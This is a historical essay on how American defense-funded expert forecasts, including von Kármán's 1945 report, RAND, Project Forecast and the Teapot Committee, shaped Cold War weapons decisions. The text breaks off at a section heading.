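# How defense-funded expert forecasting shaped Cold War technology policy

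## How expert forecasts entered American defense planning

Defense forecasting is the practice of paying experts to predict what weapons will become possible and what an adversary is likely to build, so that military planners can decide what to buy. It became a regular part of American government after the Second World War. From 1945 to the end of the Cold War, the armed services and intelligence agencies used forecasts from university scientists, industrial engineers, research institutes and their own analysts to help choose aircraft, missiles, satellites and computers. Some forecasts were very accurate, but others were badly wrong, and some of those influenced how large sums were spent.

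The use of expert forecasts in American defense planning grew out of World War II. Henry H. "Hap" Arnold commanded the Army Air Forces, which became a separate service, the Air Force, in 1947. He had watched civilian scientists and engineers develop radar, the atomic bomb and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. By September 1944, while Germany was still fighting, Arnold was thinking about the weapons of the next war. Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, a history of Air Force forecasting, quotes the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán's recollection of a talk that month in which Arnold was sure that the technical talent he needed was in the universities and among the public, outside any bureaucracy.

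Defense planners had a continuing need for forecasts because a major weapon took five to ten years to go from a decision to a working unit. Boeing won the contract for the B-52 bomber in 1946, and the first operational wing received it in 1955. Anyone who approved a bomber in 1946 was making assumptions, written or not, about the engines, air defenses and enemy of the mid-1950s.

The Soviet Union published almost nothing about its weapons and let few foreigners near them. American planners could read about British jet engines in trade magazines, but for Soviet engines they had only scraps of information from defectors, intercepted signals, and German engineers who had returned from Soviet captivity, and they had to infer the rest.

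### From forecast to budget line

The services bought several kinds of expert judgment that are easy to confuse. A technology forecast is a prediction of what machines or weapons will become feasible, and by when. A threat estimate is a judgment of what an adversary has, or will have by a given date. A feasibility panel is a group of experts who advise an official on whether, or how, a proposed system could be built.

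A hypothetical case shows how a technology forecast, a threat estimate or a feasibility panel could each lead to the same purchase. Suppose it is 1950, and no American fighter can climb above 50,000 feet. A board of engineers forecasts that by 1958 jet engines will carry a fighter to 65,000 feet, and staff officers conclude that the Air Force ought to have such a fighter. Suppose instead that intelligence analysts estimate that by 1958 the Soviet Union will have 200 bombers that cruise at 60,000 feet. The officers reach the same conclusion, because none of their fighters could reach those bombers. Or suppose that the officers already wanted the fighter, but the Secretary of Defense doubts that anyone can build it and convenes a feasibility panel. After a month with the engine makers, the panel reports that the fighter can be ready by 1958 if the engine gets priority, and the Secretary agrees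 to it.

However the officers reached their conclusion, the next document is a requirement, the official statement that a service needs a certain capability, in this case a fighter able to intercept bombers at 60,000 feet by 1958. The requirement allows the Air Force to set up a program office, pick a contractor and go to Congress for money, and the next budget includes a line such as $40 million for engine development. After that the original forecast hardly matters, because the program has a manager, a factory and a congressman who supports it.

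The Air Force can find engineers' mistakes about a fighter's engine by running it on a test stand. If analysts are wrong about the enemy bombers, the fighter may work perfectly but have no targets, and years may pass before anyone knows. An expert panel can therefore answer all of the Secretary's questions correctly and still help to waste the money, because the Secretary never asked whether the bombers were coming.

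That panel's premise about the bombers was a sponsor assumption, a belief of the sponsor that forecasters take as given and do not test. The sponsor is the body that commissions and pays for a forecast, and often also acts on it. Such assumptions could be part of the assignment. Gorn writes that the Air Force's long-range forecasters set out to relate scientific principles to weapons requirements, cost, ease of manufacture and "the presumed foreign threat." A group of aerodynamicists had no means of its own to find out what Soviet factories were making, so it would normally have had to accept its sponsor's assumptions about that.

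Forecasts of American technology also influenced forecasts of Soviet technology. Because American engineers expected a high-altitude engine by 1958, intelligence analysts had reason to expect one from Soviet engineers too. And when a forecast leads to funding for an engine, the engine is more likely to be ready by the predicted date.

### The boards, RAND and the intelligence agencies

Much of the advice came from professors who kept their university posts and served part-time. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board grew out of von Kármán's wartime group. Gorn regards it as the forerunner of the many boards that followed, including the Defense Science Board and the Army's and Navy's own groups of experts. Other professors joined summer studies, in which outside scientists met for some weeks to advise the government on one problem. In 1951 a new Science Advisory Committee also gave the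 scientists a route to the White House. According to Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, they used it to help speed up the American missile program.

The RAND Corporation was a new kind of organization, a permanent staff of civilians whose whole work was analysis for the military. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* recounts its founding. Project RAND (short for "research and development") began in December 1945 and became a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California, in March 1946. The company's founder was an old friend of Arnold's. Arnold made sure the agreement gave the researchers the unusual freedom to start their own studies and turn down Air Force requests that did not suit them. But they were advising the Air Force on what to buy while working within a company that sold it aircraft. RAND left Douglas in May 1948 and became an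 independent nonprofit corporation. This removed the manufacturer's interest, but the Air Force remained RAND's main customer.

The freedom to rewrite a question proved valuable in the early 1950s, when the Air Force asked RAND for the best way to base the bombers that would carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. The Air Force assumed that American bombers would take off first, on warning of an imminent attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, started instead from a Soviet first strike and asked which bombers would survive it. He found that those at European bases would not, so he recommended basing the force in the continental United States and refueling it in the air. Invention & Technology credits the study with making aerial refueling routine and with shifting strategic policy as a whole toward the survival of forces under attack. Although Wohlstetter had challenged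 its assumption, the Air Force accepted his result, perhaps partly because it did not have to give up any bombers.

RAND's work on satellites shows how long a proposal could take to win funding. Its first report, in May 1946, was a feasibility study of an "experimental world-circling spaceship." The report covered propellants, acceleration limits and multistage rockets in detail, and its proposed uses included reconnaissance, communications and weather forecasting. In the early 1950s, a RAND team under James Lipp argued in a study named Project Feed Back that television cameras in orbit could send the Air Force live pictures of enemy forces. Two RAND researchers, Amrom Katz and Merton Davies, repeatedly briefed officials on the idea. The study's final report appeared in 1954, and Lockheed received a contract for the satellite in 1956.

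Engineers did not work out how to transmit sharp television images from orbit until the 1970s. Another RAND researcher, Richard Raymond, had proposed a cruder scheme that needed only existing technology, in which a capsule would bring exposed film back to earth and an aircraft would catch it in midair. The Air Force objected that film was too slow. That objection was no longer persuasive after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites in 1957, and film-return satellites managed by the CIA photographed the Soviet Union through the 1960s.

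The dates suggest that RAND's 1946 report contributed less to the speed of the American response to Sputnik than Invention & Technology claims. The contract came ten years after the report, and it took a Soviet launch to overcome the sponsor's objections to the version that worked. RAND's researchers were right about the value of satellites, but they expected the television link about twenty years too early.

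Threat estimates came mainly from the intelligence agencies, which combined their views in the National Intelligence Estimates. The armed services' own intelligence branches helped draft them. Air Force officers therefore helped estimate the Soviet bomber threat, which was the justification for the Air Force's fighters.

### The dispute over military money

Kevles reports that by the late 1940s the federal government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and that the Korean War permanently raised this figure. Physics depended heavily on this money. Kaiser (2020), in a lecture at MIT, presents figures that the historian Paul Forman compiled. Funding for basic physics in the United States grew 25-fold in the fifteen years that began on the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, defense-related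 agencies provided 96 percent of the money for basic research in academic physics, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Congress created a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but the defense share rose to 98 percent by 1954.

Forman argued in 1987 that patronage on this scale redirected American physics toward applied work and techniques with a military use, and eventually changed physicists' idea of what physics was for. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that military funding had not lured physicists away from a truer physics they would otherwise have pursued. In his account, the field flourished and diversified, in particle physics as well as in the electronics the services wanted, and physicists in turn gained a say in what the services did.

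Forman and Kevles disagree partly because they compare defense-funded physics with different alternatives. Forman compares it with the physics that a patron with other interests could have funded with the same money, while Kevles compares it with what physicists could have done without the money. A grant can help a field achieve more than it otherwise would have and still steer its research, so much of the evidence for each position is compatible with the other.

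Later historians have not agreed on one answer. Naomi Oreskes concluded in a 2021 book on oceanography that Navy patronage affected the content of the science. In *Science on a Mission*, a review that shares the book's title, Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how her case studies trace the Navy's interests into the field's priorities and daily practice. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, warn against inferring a study's results from its source of funding. Their best example, which resembles a threat estimate, is a military-funded project at the Russian Research Center that interviewed Soviet refugees. The researchers found a political system that was steadier, less uniform and more popular with its own people than officials in Washington wanted to believe.

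Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, accepts that military funding had pervasive and often harmful effects, but doubts that "following the money" explains enough, since it cannot show why senior officials thought science would win the Cold War or why the public tended to agree. The sociologist Christian Dayé found a similar shared faith behind two prediction techniques from RAND: the Delphi method, which polls experts through repeated anonymous questionnaires, and political gaming, in which players represent governments and act out a crisis. The techniques rest on quite different ideas of how knowledge works, but their inventors shared a sense of danger and a belief that social science could give foreign policy a rational basis. Dayé adds that this belief suited everyone, because officials could hope to base decisions on evidence, the public could trust science to correct its leaders'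 irrationalities, and the experts gained an authority that they carefully cultivated.

Influence is very hard to prove when experts and their sponsor already share a belief. In the example of the invented fighter, the engineers on the panel could have worried about high-altitude bombers for years before the Air Force, which shared that worry, picked them because it knew their views. They would then report that the fighter was urgent without any pressure, the files would contain no improper letter, and each engineer would have said the same without being paid. The Air Force would still have settled the answer by choosing whom to ask. The report's effect on the Air Force is just as unclear, since it might well have built the fighter anyway. Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, criticizes moralistic and sometimes tendentious claims about the state and the academy, and recommends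 tracing postwar ideas back to the interwar years and earlier. That is sound advice here, because a conviction an expert already held in 1935 did not come from a contract signed in 1950.

Historians were still debating such a case in 2026. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous in 1968 for a public critique of missile defense, a subject on which they also advised the government in secret. In January 2026 Benjamin Wilson argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, replied that Wilson's article and the evidence it cites leave it unclear whether they made any such calculation. Wilson and Bernstein also disagree about a 1960 letter. Wilson reads it as Bethe's recommendation of $335 million for missile defense,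 while Bernstein finds it ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a $63 million cut. Bernstein also points out that Garwin wrote to every senator in July 1969 to oppose the Safeguard missile-defense system, and said in the letter that he had contributed to its concepts. This weakens any charge of concealment, but it does not show what Bethe or Garwin would have advised without decades of defense work behind him. The government has since closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds.

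Motives may stay out of reach, but contracts, dates and budgets often do not. Five questions make use of them.

1. **Who paid, and what did they stand to gain?** A service that will fly the new fighter wants a different answer from a budget office that would have to find the money.
2. **Did the forecast come before or after the decision?** A forecast written afterward may help to win over Congress, but it cannot have caused the choice. Where sponsor and forecaster agreed from the start, even a forecast that came first may have changed nothing, and the best evidence is a sponsor who changed course.
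3. **What changed in money or doctrine?** A contract, a budget line or a new rule for basing bombers counts. Praise from a general does not.
4. **What did nobody question?** The wording of the original request is usually the place to look, because a sponsor assumption tends to sit in the question and not in the answer.
5. **How did it turn out?** For a technology forecast, this means comparing the promised date with the date when the machine worked. For a threat estimate, it means finding out what the adversary really had, sometimes decades later. A feasibility panel that says yes gets its test when somebody builds the system. If the panel says no and the sponsor drops the idea, there may never be a test at all.

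## The Air Force's long-range technology forecasts, 1945 to 1986

Between 1945 and 1986 the Air Force commissioned five broad technology forecasts, about one every ten years, each looking one to three decades ahead. Some changed the Air Force's budgets and organization, and one had no influence. Their influence depended less on their accuracy than one might expect.

Gorn is the main source for all five studies. He wrote his history as a member of the Air Force's history office and interviewed several of the men who had run the studies. He criticizes the Air Force for gradually pushing outside scientists out of its forecasting. But he often measures a forecast's success by how warmly the Air Force received it, and most of the favorable verdicts he quotes come from people who had taken part.

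### Toward New Horizons, 1945

In September 1944, von Kármán later recalled, he and Arnold sat in a car at the end of a runway at La Guardia Field in New York. Arnold wanted to know what air power would look like in "five years, or ten, or sixty-five," and asked him to assemble a group of scientists and write a report. Von Kármán was recovering from cancer surgery and did not want to work in the Pentagon. Arnold promised to be his only boss and set no deadline.

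Arnold's request reflected several of his own assumptions. He expected the next aggressor to strike the United States first, leaving it no time to mobilize, and he believed that Americans would not support a large standing army. He suggested that the scientists concentrate on offensive weapons rather than countermeasures. He also asked how much of the budget should go to research, a question in which the researchers had a stake.

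Von Kármán recruited 33 colleagues, mainly from the California Institute of Technology and MIT. Gorn describes them as academics, although they included George Schairer, an engineer at Boeing. Von Kármán had to stop consulting for Northrop and General Electric and step down as chairman of Aerojet, a rocket company in which he was a major shareholder.

German engineers had already begun designing much of what the group forecast. In May 1945 von Kármán reached a secret research institute in a forest near Braunschweig, whose 56 buildings the Germans had disguised as farmhouses. The Americans microfilmed about three million documents from the site. Von Kármán's colleagues also questioned Wernher von Braun, whose team had built the V-2 rocket. In an interim report to Arnold in August, von Kármán predicted aircraft much faster than sound, unmanned weapons with ranges of several thousand miles,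 and missiles that would seek out and destroy the bombers of the day.

All of these existed within about fifteen years. But German engineers had already tested swept wings in wind tunnels and done the calculations for a missile that could cross an ocean. Von Kármán's forecasts were less accurate when he had no existing work to examine. He had great faith in nuclear-powered aircraft, but none ever flew, and the government spent about $1 billion on the idea before President Kennedy ended the work in 1961.

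The full report, *Toward New Horizons*, reached Arnold in December 1945 and contained 32 studies. Von Kármán answered the budget question by proposing that the service spend 5 percent of its annual wartime budget on research. He expected the peacetime budget to be 15 to 20 percent of the wartime one, so research would have taken between a quarter and a third of it. Congress instead cut the research request for 1947 from $186 million to $111 million. The report still helped put missiles into the service's five-year research plan, and in 1946 a contractor began to study an intercontinental missile.

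One of the two institutions that were its most lasting results was the Scientific Advisory Board, which von Kármán had requested as a permanent version of his group. The board first met in June 1946 but almost ceased to exist in its second year. By October 1947 it had disappeared from the Air Force's organization charts, and while von Kármán was on vacation in Paris, his secretary had to stop the guided-missile division from taking over his office and her desk. He didn't secure the board's position until the spring of 1948, when it was placed directly under the Chief of Staff.

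The other institution was a separate command for research and development, which the Air Force created in January 1950. Von Kármán had recommended separating research from purchasing in 1945, but it took a second report to make that happen. Brigadier General Donald Putt, who ran research on the Air Staff and regarded von Kármán as his mentor, wanted the command, as did the young technical officers around him. One of them wrote a speech for the Chief of Staff inviting the board to study how the Air Force organized its research, and the Vice Chief, Muir Fairchild, delivered it. For the study panel, Putt and von Kármán then picked a chairman and a leading member who they knew favored reform. The panel recommended a separate command. The leaders of the Air Staff rejected the idea almost unanimously on January 2, 1950, but the next day Fairchild announced that the command would go ahead.

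Putt had determined the answer by choosing whom to ask, as the Air Force did in the hypothetical case of the high-altitude fighter. He did it to bypass most of the sponsor's senior staff, who expected every dollar for research to come out of their budgets.

### Woods Hole, 1957 and 1958

In 1955 General Thomas Power, who then headed the research command, had six panels of insiders forecast technology in their own fields. Their conclusions differed so widely that he looked for outsiders to reconcile them. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, took the contract, which eventually grew to $825,000. Under it, von Kármán directed a summer study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and again in 1958. The study drew 198 participants and 105 consultants, about nine times as many people as he had recruited in 1944, but most stayed only a few days. Von Kármán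 was in his late seventies by the end and spent much of his time in Europe on work for NATO.

In the first summer, several of the scientists, including von Kármán, wanted to consider satellites. Air Force officials discouraged them because the service's top priority was the intercontinental missile, and the officials feared that Congress would treat satellites as another extravagance. According to an account that Gorn quotes, most of those present ridiculed the military use of space, and it was "ruled off the agenda." After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, the Air Force scrapped the report it had just received and asked for another that took account of the space age.

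By the second summer the two sides had reversed their positions. The research command now wanted a study centered on space, while von Kármán warned against "exaggerated emphasis" on rockets and insisted on covering all of air power. The 1958 report discussed space at length, including reconnaissance and weather satellites and a possible base on the moon, but it also dealt at length with engines, materials and non-nuclear weapons. The generals found it irrelevant to catching up with the Soviet Union, though they did not think it was wrong. Gorn concludes that it had no influence.

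A few months before Sputnik, civilian scientists tried to discuss satellites, and officers stopped them. Air Force leaders later concluded that civilian scientists needed military supervision, but this sequence of events does not support that conclusion.

The report failed partly because of Sputnik and partly because many senior generals objected to its sections on limited war. These generals had come up through the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, and they thought nuclear deterrence had to come first. The scientists had recommended large long-range transports, aircraft that could take off vertically or from short runways, and weapons that could hit small targets on the ground. Six years later, after the Kennedy administration had asked the services to prepare for limited wars, another group of forecasters recommended all of these again, and the Air Force was delighted.

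### The decline of the Scientific Advisory Board

The board had supplied many of the people at Woods Hole and shared in the disappointment. Putt, who had retired from the Air Force, became the board's chairman at the end of 1958. He was also president of the United Technology Corporation, a maker of rocket motors. In December 1961 *The New York Times* raised questions about the two positions after the company won a large research contract. Putt had resigned from the board two months before the article appeared, but Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara canceled all appointments to the board while his department reviewed possible conflicts of interest. The board was virtually inactive until March 1962.

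Gorn reports no evidence that Putt influenced the award. But the case drew McNamara's attention to the size of the board, which had 160 members and consultants. He told Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert to cut it by at least half, and preferably to about 20. They settled on 70, starting in January 1963.

The scandal had involved an industrialist on the board, but the remedy for conflicts of interest helped shift the membership toward industry. Gorn writes that the board lost university professors rather than members from aerospace firms and private laboratories. Academics still made up about half of the board in 1970, but around 20 percent by 1983.

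The board's work also became narrower. Before 1959 about 5 percent of its reports dealt with a specific weapon, and afterward about 30 percent did. When the board attempted a broad study again, on tactical air warfare, the Air Force asked 75 organizations to criticize the result and promised them that the board would not see their comments. The Air Force's official reply, in December 1965, was mostly that it was already doing what the board recommended. From 1968 a group made up largely of Air Force staff chose the board's projects.

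### Project Forecast, 1963 and 1964

Zuckert felt an "intellectual staleness" had settled over Air Force thinking. He decided to remedy this by asking General Bernard Schriever for a new survey of technology. Schriever had run the Air Force's ballistic missile program in the 1950s and now headed Air Force Systems Command. This enlarged successor to the research command managed weapons from the first studies through production. Zuckert kept McNamara's office out of the planning because he feared it would turn the study into a drawn-out review of the whole department. Curtis LeMay, the Chief of Staff, signed the order on March 9, 1963.

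Schriever and his project manager, Major General Charles Terhune, designed the study as a series of filters. About a dozen technology panels first listed what might become feasible in fields such as propulsion, materials, guidance and data processing. They looked for ideas that were directly useful to national security, very likely to work, a major advance over planned systems, and reasonable in cost. A threat panel compared each candidate with the weapons that hostile powers had or might acquire. A policy panel sorted the candidates by how well they served American foreign policy. Five capability panels translated the remaining candidates into weapons and support systems. A cost panel supplied estimates, and a last panel, for "analysis, evaluation and synthesis," used them to choose the systems that gave the most for the money.

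The CX-X, a proposed heavy transport, shows how the stages fitted together. The materials specialists were excited about boron filaments, which were ten times as strong as steel and much lighter. Set in plastic, the filaments might reduce an aircraft's dead weight by as much as three-quarters. The engine specialists expected turbofans that burned far less fuel. The administration wanted to be able to respond to small wars without using nuclear weapons, which meant getting troops and tanks quickly to places where the United States had no bases. An enormous aircraft that could fly there nonstop suited both the specialists and the administration. The panels thought that cargo planes might eventually weigh as much as two million pounds when loaded.

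Schriever's procedure put the engineers' ideas through several filters but never did the same for the strategy behind them. His staff reviewed current doctrine and decided that the United States might have to fight major conventional wars, or wars with small nuclear weapons, and could win them without setting off a global nuclear war. Many of the recommendations depended on this judgment, including a precise manned bomber and a new class of low-yield nuclear bombs. The second filter could eliminate ideas that did not fit the strategy.

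Between 400 and 500 people took part, most of them in Los Angeles in the summer of 1963. They came from 28 Air Force organizations, 13 major and 49 lesser government agencies, 26 universities, 70 corporations and 10 nonprofit institutions. Civilians chaired three-quarters of the technology panels, and officers chaired most of the capability panels. Gorn treats Schriever's wide circle of friends in science and industry as one of the study's great strengths, and he is probably right. But that circle also meant that a vice president of Aerojet led the panel on communications, and that the consultants included the vice chairman of Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, a large missile contractor. Many of the 70 corporations could expect to bid for work the panels recommended, and the fuss about Putt's two jobs had begun less than two years earlier.

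Schriever began promoting the results before the final report was ready. He briefed Zuckert and LeMay at the start of September 1963 and McNamara on October 24. McNamara liked what he heard and invited Schriever to propose changes to the research budget for fiscal year 1965, delaying the budget's printing to leave time for them. The amendments reached him on November 22, the day of President Kennedy's assassination. Government business stopped, and the proposals missed the budget.

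Schriever delivered the 25-volume study in March 1964. That month his command began design studies for the CX-X heavy transport, and it soon opened offices for a Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a vertical-takeoff transport and a "Hitting Missile" that would strike within ten feet of its aim point. Within about six months the Air Force had approved three squadrons of the CX-X, which it now called the C-5A.

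In July 1966 Systems Command complained that the war in Vietnam and McNamara's tighter management had left the programs that came out of the study short of money. It had submitted eight plans for developing composites, materials made from strong filaments set in plastic, and the Defense Department had limited their funding to 17 percent of the amount proposed. The department had also turned down a new missile guidance system in 1964 and allowed less than 20 percent of the request for a hypersonic engine. Schriever, about to retire, spoke of a "technologically stagnant force." These complaints came from the organization that wanted the money, and 17 percent of a very ambitious request may still have been a useful sum. Even so, they suggest that the Air Force did not simply carry out the forecast.

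### The C-5A and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

The C-5A was the study's most important recommendation, but the Air Force had wanted such an aircraft before the panels met. It had considered a six-engine heavy transport called the CX-4 and rejected it in 1962 as too small an advance on the transport it was already buying. The panels made a case for better engines and lighter materials, which helped turn a rejected design into a program.

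Schriever was so confident that he moved the target date up from late 1971 to early 1969, before anyone had built or tested the engines. Lockheed won the contract in 1965, and the aircraft entered service in 1970. In November 1968 an Air Force cost analyst, Ernest Fitzgerald, told Congress that the program might run $2 billion over its budget. The Air Force cut its order from 120 aircraft to 81.

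The boron composites were not ready, so Lockheed built the C-5A mainly of aluminum and had to pare down the structure to meet its weight limits. The wings cracked early, so the Air Force restricted the loads and, in the 1980s, paid for new wings on 77 aircraft. At under 800,000 pounds, the C-5A was also less than half the weight of the largest transports the panels had imagined.

The C-5A moved heavy equipment as the forecasters had hoped. It flew tanks to Israel during the war of October 1973 and carried much of the heaviest cargo to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. The last C-5A retired in 2017, though later versions stayed in service.

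The orbiting laboratory ended sooner. McNamara announced it in December 1963, several weeks after the October briefing but three months before Schriever delivered his report. Air Force planners had been asking for a military space station since the late 1950s, so it is hard to say how much the study mattered. Schriever's staff had proposed the laboratory to test how useful people would be for surveillance from orbit. Its main equipment was to be a large secret camera for photographing the Soviet Union. The program made one uncrewed test flight, in 1966, and spent about $1.5 billion. Meanwhile, uncrewed satellites were taking better and better photographs. The Nixon administration canceled the laboratory in June 1969, before any astronaut flew in it.

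### The "airplane business"

Colonel Ray Soper, who managed programming for the study, said in 1966 that its purpose had been "to get the Air Force back into the airplane business" after ten years of preoccupation with missiles. Zuckert denied that this had been a motive. Gorn reports both statements in a footnote and does not say which is correct.

Considerable evidence supports Soper. McNamara's department had doubts about the future of manned aircraft. The Air Force had already lost the F-108 interceptor, and the B-70 bomber was under constant pressure. In the fall of 1963 Schriever used the preliminary results to argue publicly that aircraft technology had not reached a plateau, and one of his panels identified more than 40 possible new piloted systems. Most of the weapons his staff proposed in the final report were aircraft or weapons for them to carry. But Schriever had made his name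 with missiles, and the study also called for better missile guidance and a reusable space launcher.

Zuckert may well have been truthful about his reasons. He gave Schriever a free hand and, by his own estimate, spent no more than twenty hours on the project. He could have wanted fresh thinking while the officers who responded hoped for new airplanes. There is no sign that the panels seriously considered whether the Air Force might need fewer kinds of aircraft than it had.

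### The claim that Project Forecast succeeded

Participants later remembered Project Forecast fondly. Zuckert called it his greatest accomplishment in office. Alexander Flax, the Air Force's research chief from 1963 to 1969, credited it with the C-5A's new type of engine, composites and the Hitting Missile. In an interview about ten years after the study, Schriever, who had been gloomier in 1966, added the A-10 attack aircraft and the "smart" bombs of the late Vietnam War. Lawrence Skantze, who had worked on the study as a young officer and was running Systems Command by 1986, said in the Air & Space Forces Association's *USAF in the Twenty-first Century* (1986) that it had also helped to produce commercial jumbo jets and the Space Shuttle.

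Some of this is accurate. The C-5A's engine saved fuel by passing a large volume of air around its core instead of through it, and nearly all airliners now use engines of this kind. Boeing lost the competition for the C-5A and went on to build the 747. Peter Murray, who worked on the study and later directed an Air Force laboratory, described another effect, which would be harder to document. He recalled that hundreds of engineers went home enthusiastic and found money for the new ideas in their local budgets even while Washington was cutting the official programs.

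The trouble is that all these lists contain only successes. The study's other main proposals had mixed fortunes:

| Proposal in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Manned bomber for precise, limited strikes | The idea led to the B-1, which became operational in 1986 |
| Air-to-ground missile accurate to ten feet | Laser-guided bombs did a similar job over North Vietnam in 1972 |
| Intercontinental missile accurate to a tenth of a nautical mile | The MX missile achieved this in the 1980s |
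| Reusable space launcher to reduce costs | NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011, but launches remained very expensive |
| Vertical-takeoff strike aircraft and light transport | The Air Force put neither into service during the Cold War |
| Reconnaissance aircraft flying at six times the speed of sound | None entered service during the Cold War |
| Nuclear bombs that work by fusion alone | No country has fielded one |

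Even when a forecast succeeded, the technology often differed from what the panels had predicted. They expected air-to-ground missiles to find their targets by matching images, but most of the guided bombs of 1972 followed a laser beam. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987), an article in a magazine friendly to the Air Force, concedes that boron never became a standard material for airframes. Designers used it for parts such as the tail surfaces of the F-14 and F-15, and graphite took over its larger role. The article still counts the forecast as eventually correct, a standard that almost any forecast of better materials would have met.

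The same article describes a larger omission. The study did not recommend heavy investment in computers and software, because the electronics industry was expected to provide what the military needed. The industry produced faster machines, but it designed its small processors for commercial customers. The Defense Department later had to push companies into developing fast chips for weapons.

Project Forecast was influential and made several good predictions, but it is much harder to show that the Air Force would have bought very different things without it. The Air Force had wanted something like the heavy transport and the space station before the project began.

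### New Horizons II and Forecast II

General David Jones, the Chief of Staff, ordered the next forecast in August 1974, after the American withdrawal from Vietnam and the oil embargo of 1973. Its organizers named it New Horizons II after von Kármán's report but used a different method. All 49 members belonged to the Air Staff, and all but one were military officers. Almost half came from the office for plans and operations, and fewer than a quarter from research and development. The Scientific Advisory Board and other civilian scientists served only as consultants. The panels began with detailed instructions on what to cover and wrote their reports alongside their normal duties.

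The officers recommended better data processing for commanders, satellites that could survive an attack, research on laser weapons, and aircraft that could fight at night and in bad weather. They also wanted a digital map of the world to use with the Global Positioning System, the satellite navigation network that the Defense Department was starting to develop. Gorn calls the study conservative and says it had little influence on research spending. Yet in the Gulf War of 1991, American forces relied heavily on satellite navigation and night attacks. Like von Kármán in Germany, the officers had the advantage of forecasting technologies that engineers were already working on.

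Skantze began the last of the five, Forecast II, in 1985. He copied the panels and filters of Schriever's study but changed the membership. Gorn counts 107 panelists, while the Air & Space Forces Association gives a figure of 175 that may include other participants. By Gorn's account, every panelist worked for the Air Force. Most were civilians, chiefly scientists and engineers from Systems Command's laboratories. Companies could present ideas to the panels but could not sit on them, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because newspapers were then reporting widely on contractors who overcharged for spare parts.

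The staff asked universities, companies and the public for suggestions and received about 1,100. The panels produced about 900 more. All of the panels' ideas went through the screening process, but the staff rejected 90 percent of the outside ideas without formal review. The staff said that contractors tended to propose safe, short-term projects that would assure them a profit, and that many of the other suggestions were too expensive or too far-fetched. Perhaps the staff were right about most of the ideas they rejected. But the panels also had an interest in the outcome, since the laboratories would receive money to develop whatever the study endorsed.

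Further rounds reduced the list to 400. A small committee then met in private to choose the final 70, 39 technologies and 31 systems. Most committee members commanded or directed Systems Command laboratories, and according to Gorn they argued with special passion when their own organizations' projects came up for a vote.

Skantze asked the Scientific Advisory Board for its opinion only after the study was complete. The board's chairman, Robert Lucky, reported that some of the 70 had good potential, but that in many other cases his reviewers had found "old programs into which program managers were trying to breathe new life."

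The Air Force funded Forecast II despite the board's doubts. Skantze told the laboratories to shift 10 percent of their work to Forecast II projects. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, the Air Force added $147 million to a science and technology budget of about $1.5 billion for fiscal year 1988. A survey of 24 companies found that they were devoting nearly $870 million of their own research to related work. By this time the good reputation of Schriever's study had become an argument for its successor. Major David Glasgow, manager of the Forecast II program office, said that the first Forecast had been "extremely conservative" and that he expected the new one to prove so too.

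Skantze's staff called the National Aerospace Plane their flagship project. It was meant to take off from a runway and fly into orbit. The Defense Department's research agency and NASA had been involved from the start, so the forecasters were again endorsing something that already had a sponsor. Skantze said the study had confirmed that the necessary technologies were "now within our reach." The government abandoned the program in the 1990s without building the plane.

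## The panel that made the case for the intercontinental missile, 1953 to 1955

One narrow forecast had a greater effect on the Air Force's weapons than its broad forecasts, which each covered dozens of technologies. In February 1954 a committee of eleven scientists and engineers told the Air Force that it could have an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to reach the Soviet Union from the United States, within six to eight years. The Air Force ordered a crash program within six weeks, and the first missiles were ready in September 1959.

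The Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee became better known as the Teapot Committee, after its code name. It assessed whether an intercontinental missile was feasible, and its answer depended on a forecast about another technology, the hydrogen bomb.

### Why the missile looked impractical

The Air Force's Atlas missile began as a study contract with the aircraft maker Convair in January 1951. According to Neufeld's (1990) official history of the program, the missile originally had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles, and half of all shots had to land within 1,500 feet of the target. That allowed an error of about 1/20,000 of the distance. In September Convair proposed a rocket 160 feet long. It would have needed five engines with a combined thrust of 656,000 pounds, according to *Technology and the Air Force* (Neufeld, Watson and Chenoweth, 1997).

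Nobody knew how to bring the warhead down intact, either. The slender cones that engineers had expected to cut through the atmosphere absorbed the heat and melted in tests. The Air Force also had two alternatives, the Snark and the Navaho, which were winged missiles that flew like pilotless airplanes. It had long expected to have them sooner than a ballistic missile.

The prospects for the Atlas improved in the second half of 1952. *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes how H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, solved the heating problem in principle by making the nose blunt. A blunt nose pushes a shock wave ahead of it, which carries away much of the heat. On November 1 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons (megatons)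 of TNT. The device weighed 82 tons, far too much for any missile, but in December the Atomic Energy Commission predicted nuclear weapons weighing only 3,000 pounds.

The Scientific Advisory Board quickly recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to one mile. The Air Staff, the officers who ran Air Force headquarters, objected because they feared that easier requirements for the Atlas would hurt the Snark and the Navaho. In a compromise in spring 1953, they accepted the 3,000-pound warhead and a smaller missile but kept the accuracy requirement at 1,500 feet. At that point the Air Force did not expect a working Atlas until after 1965.

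### The forecast of a lighter bomb

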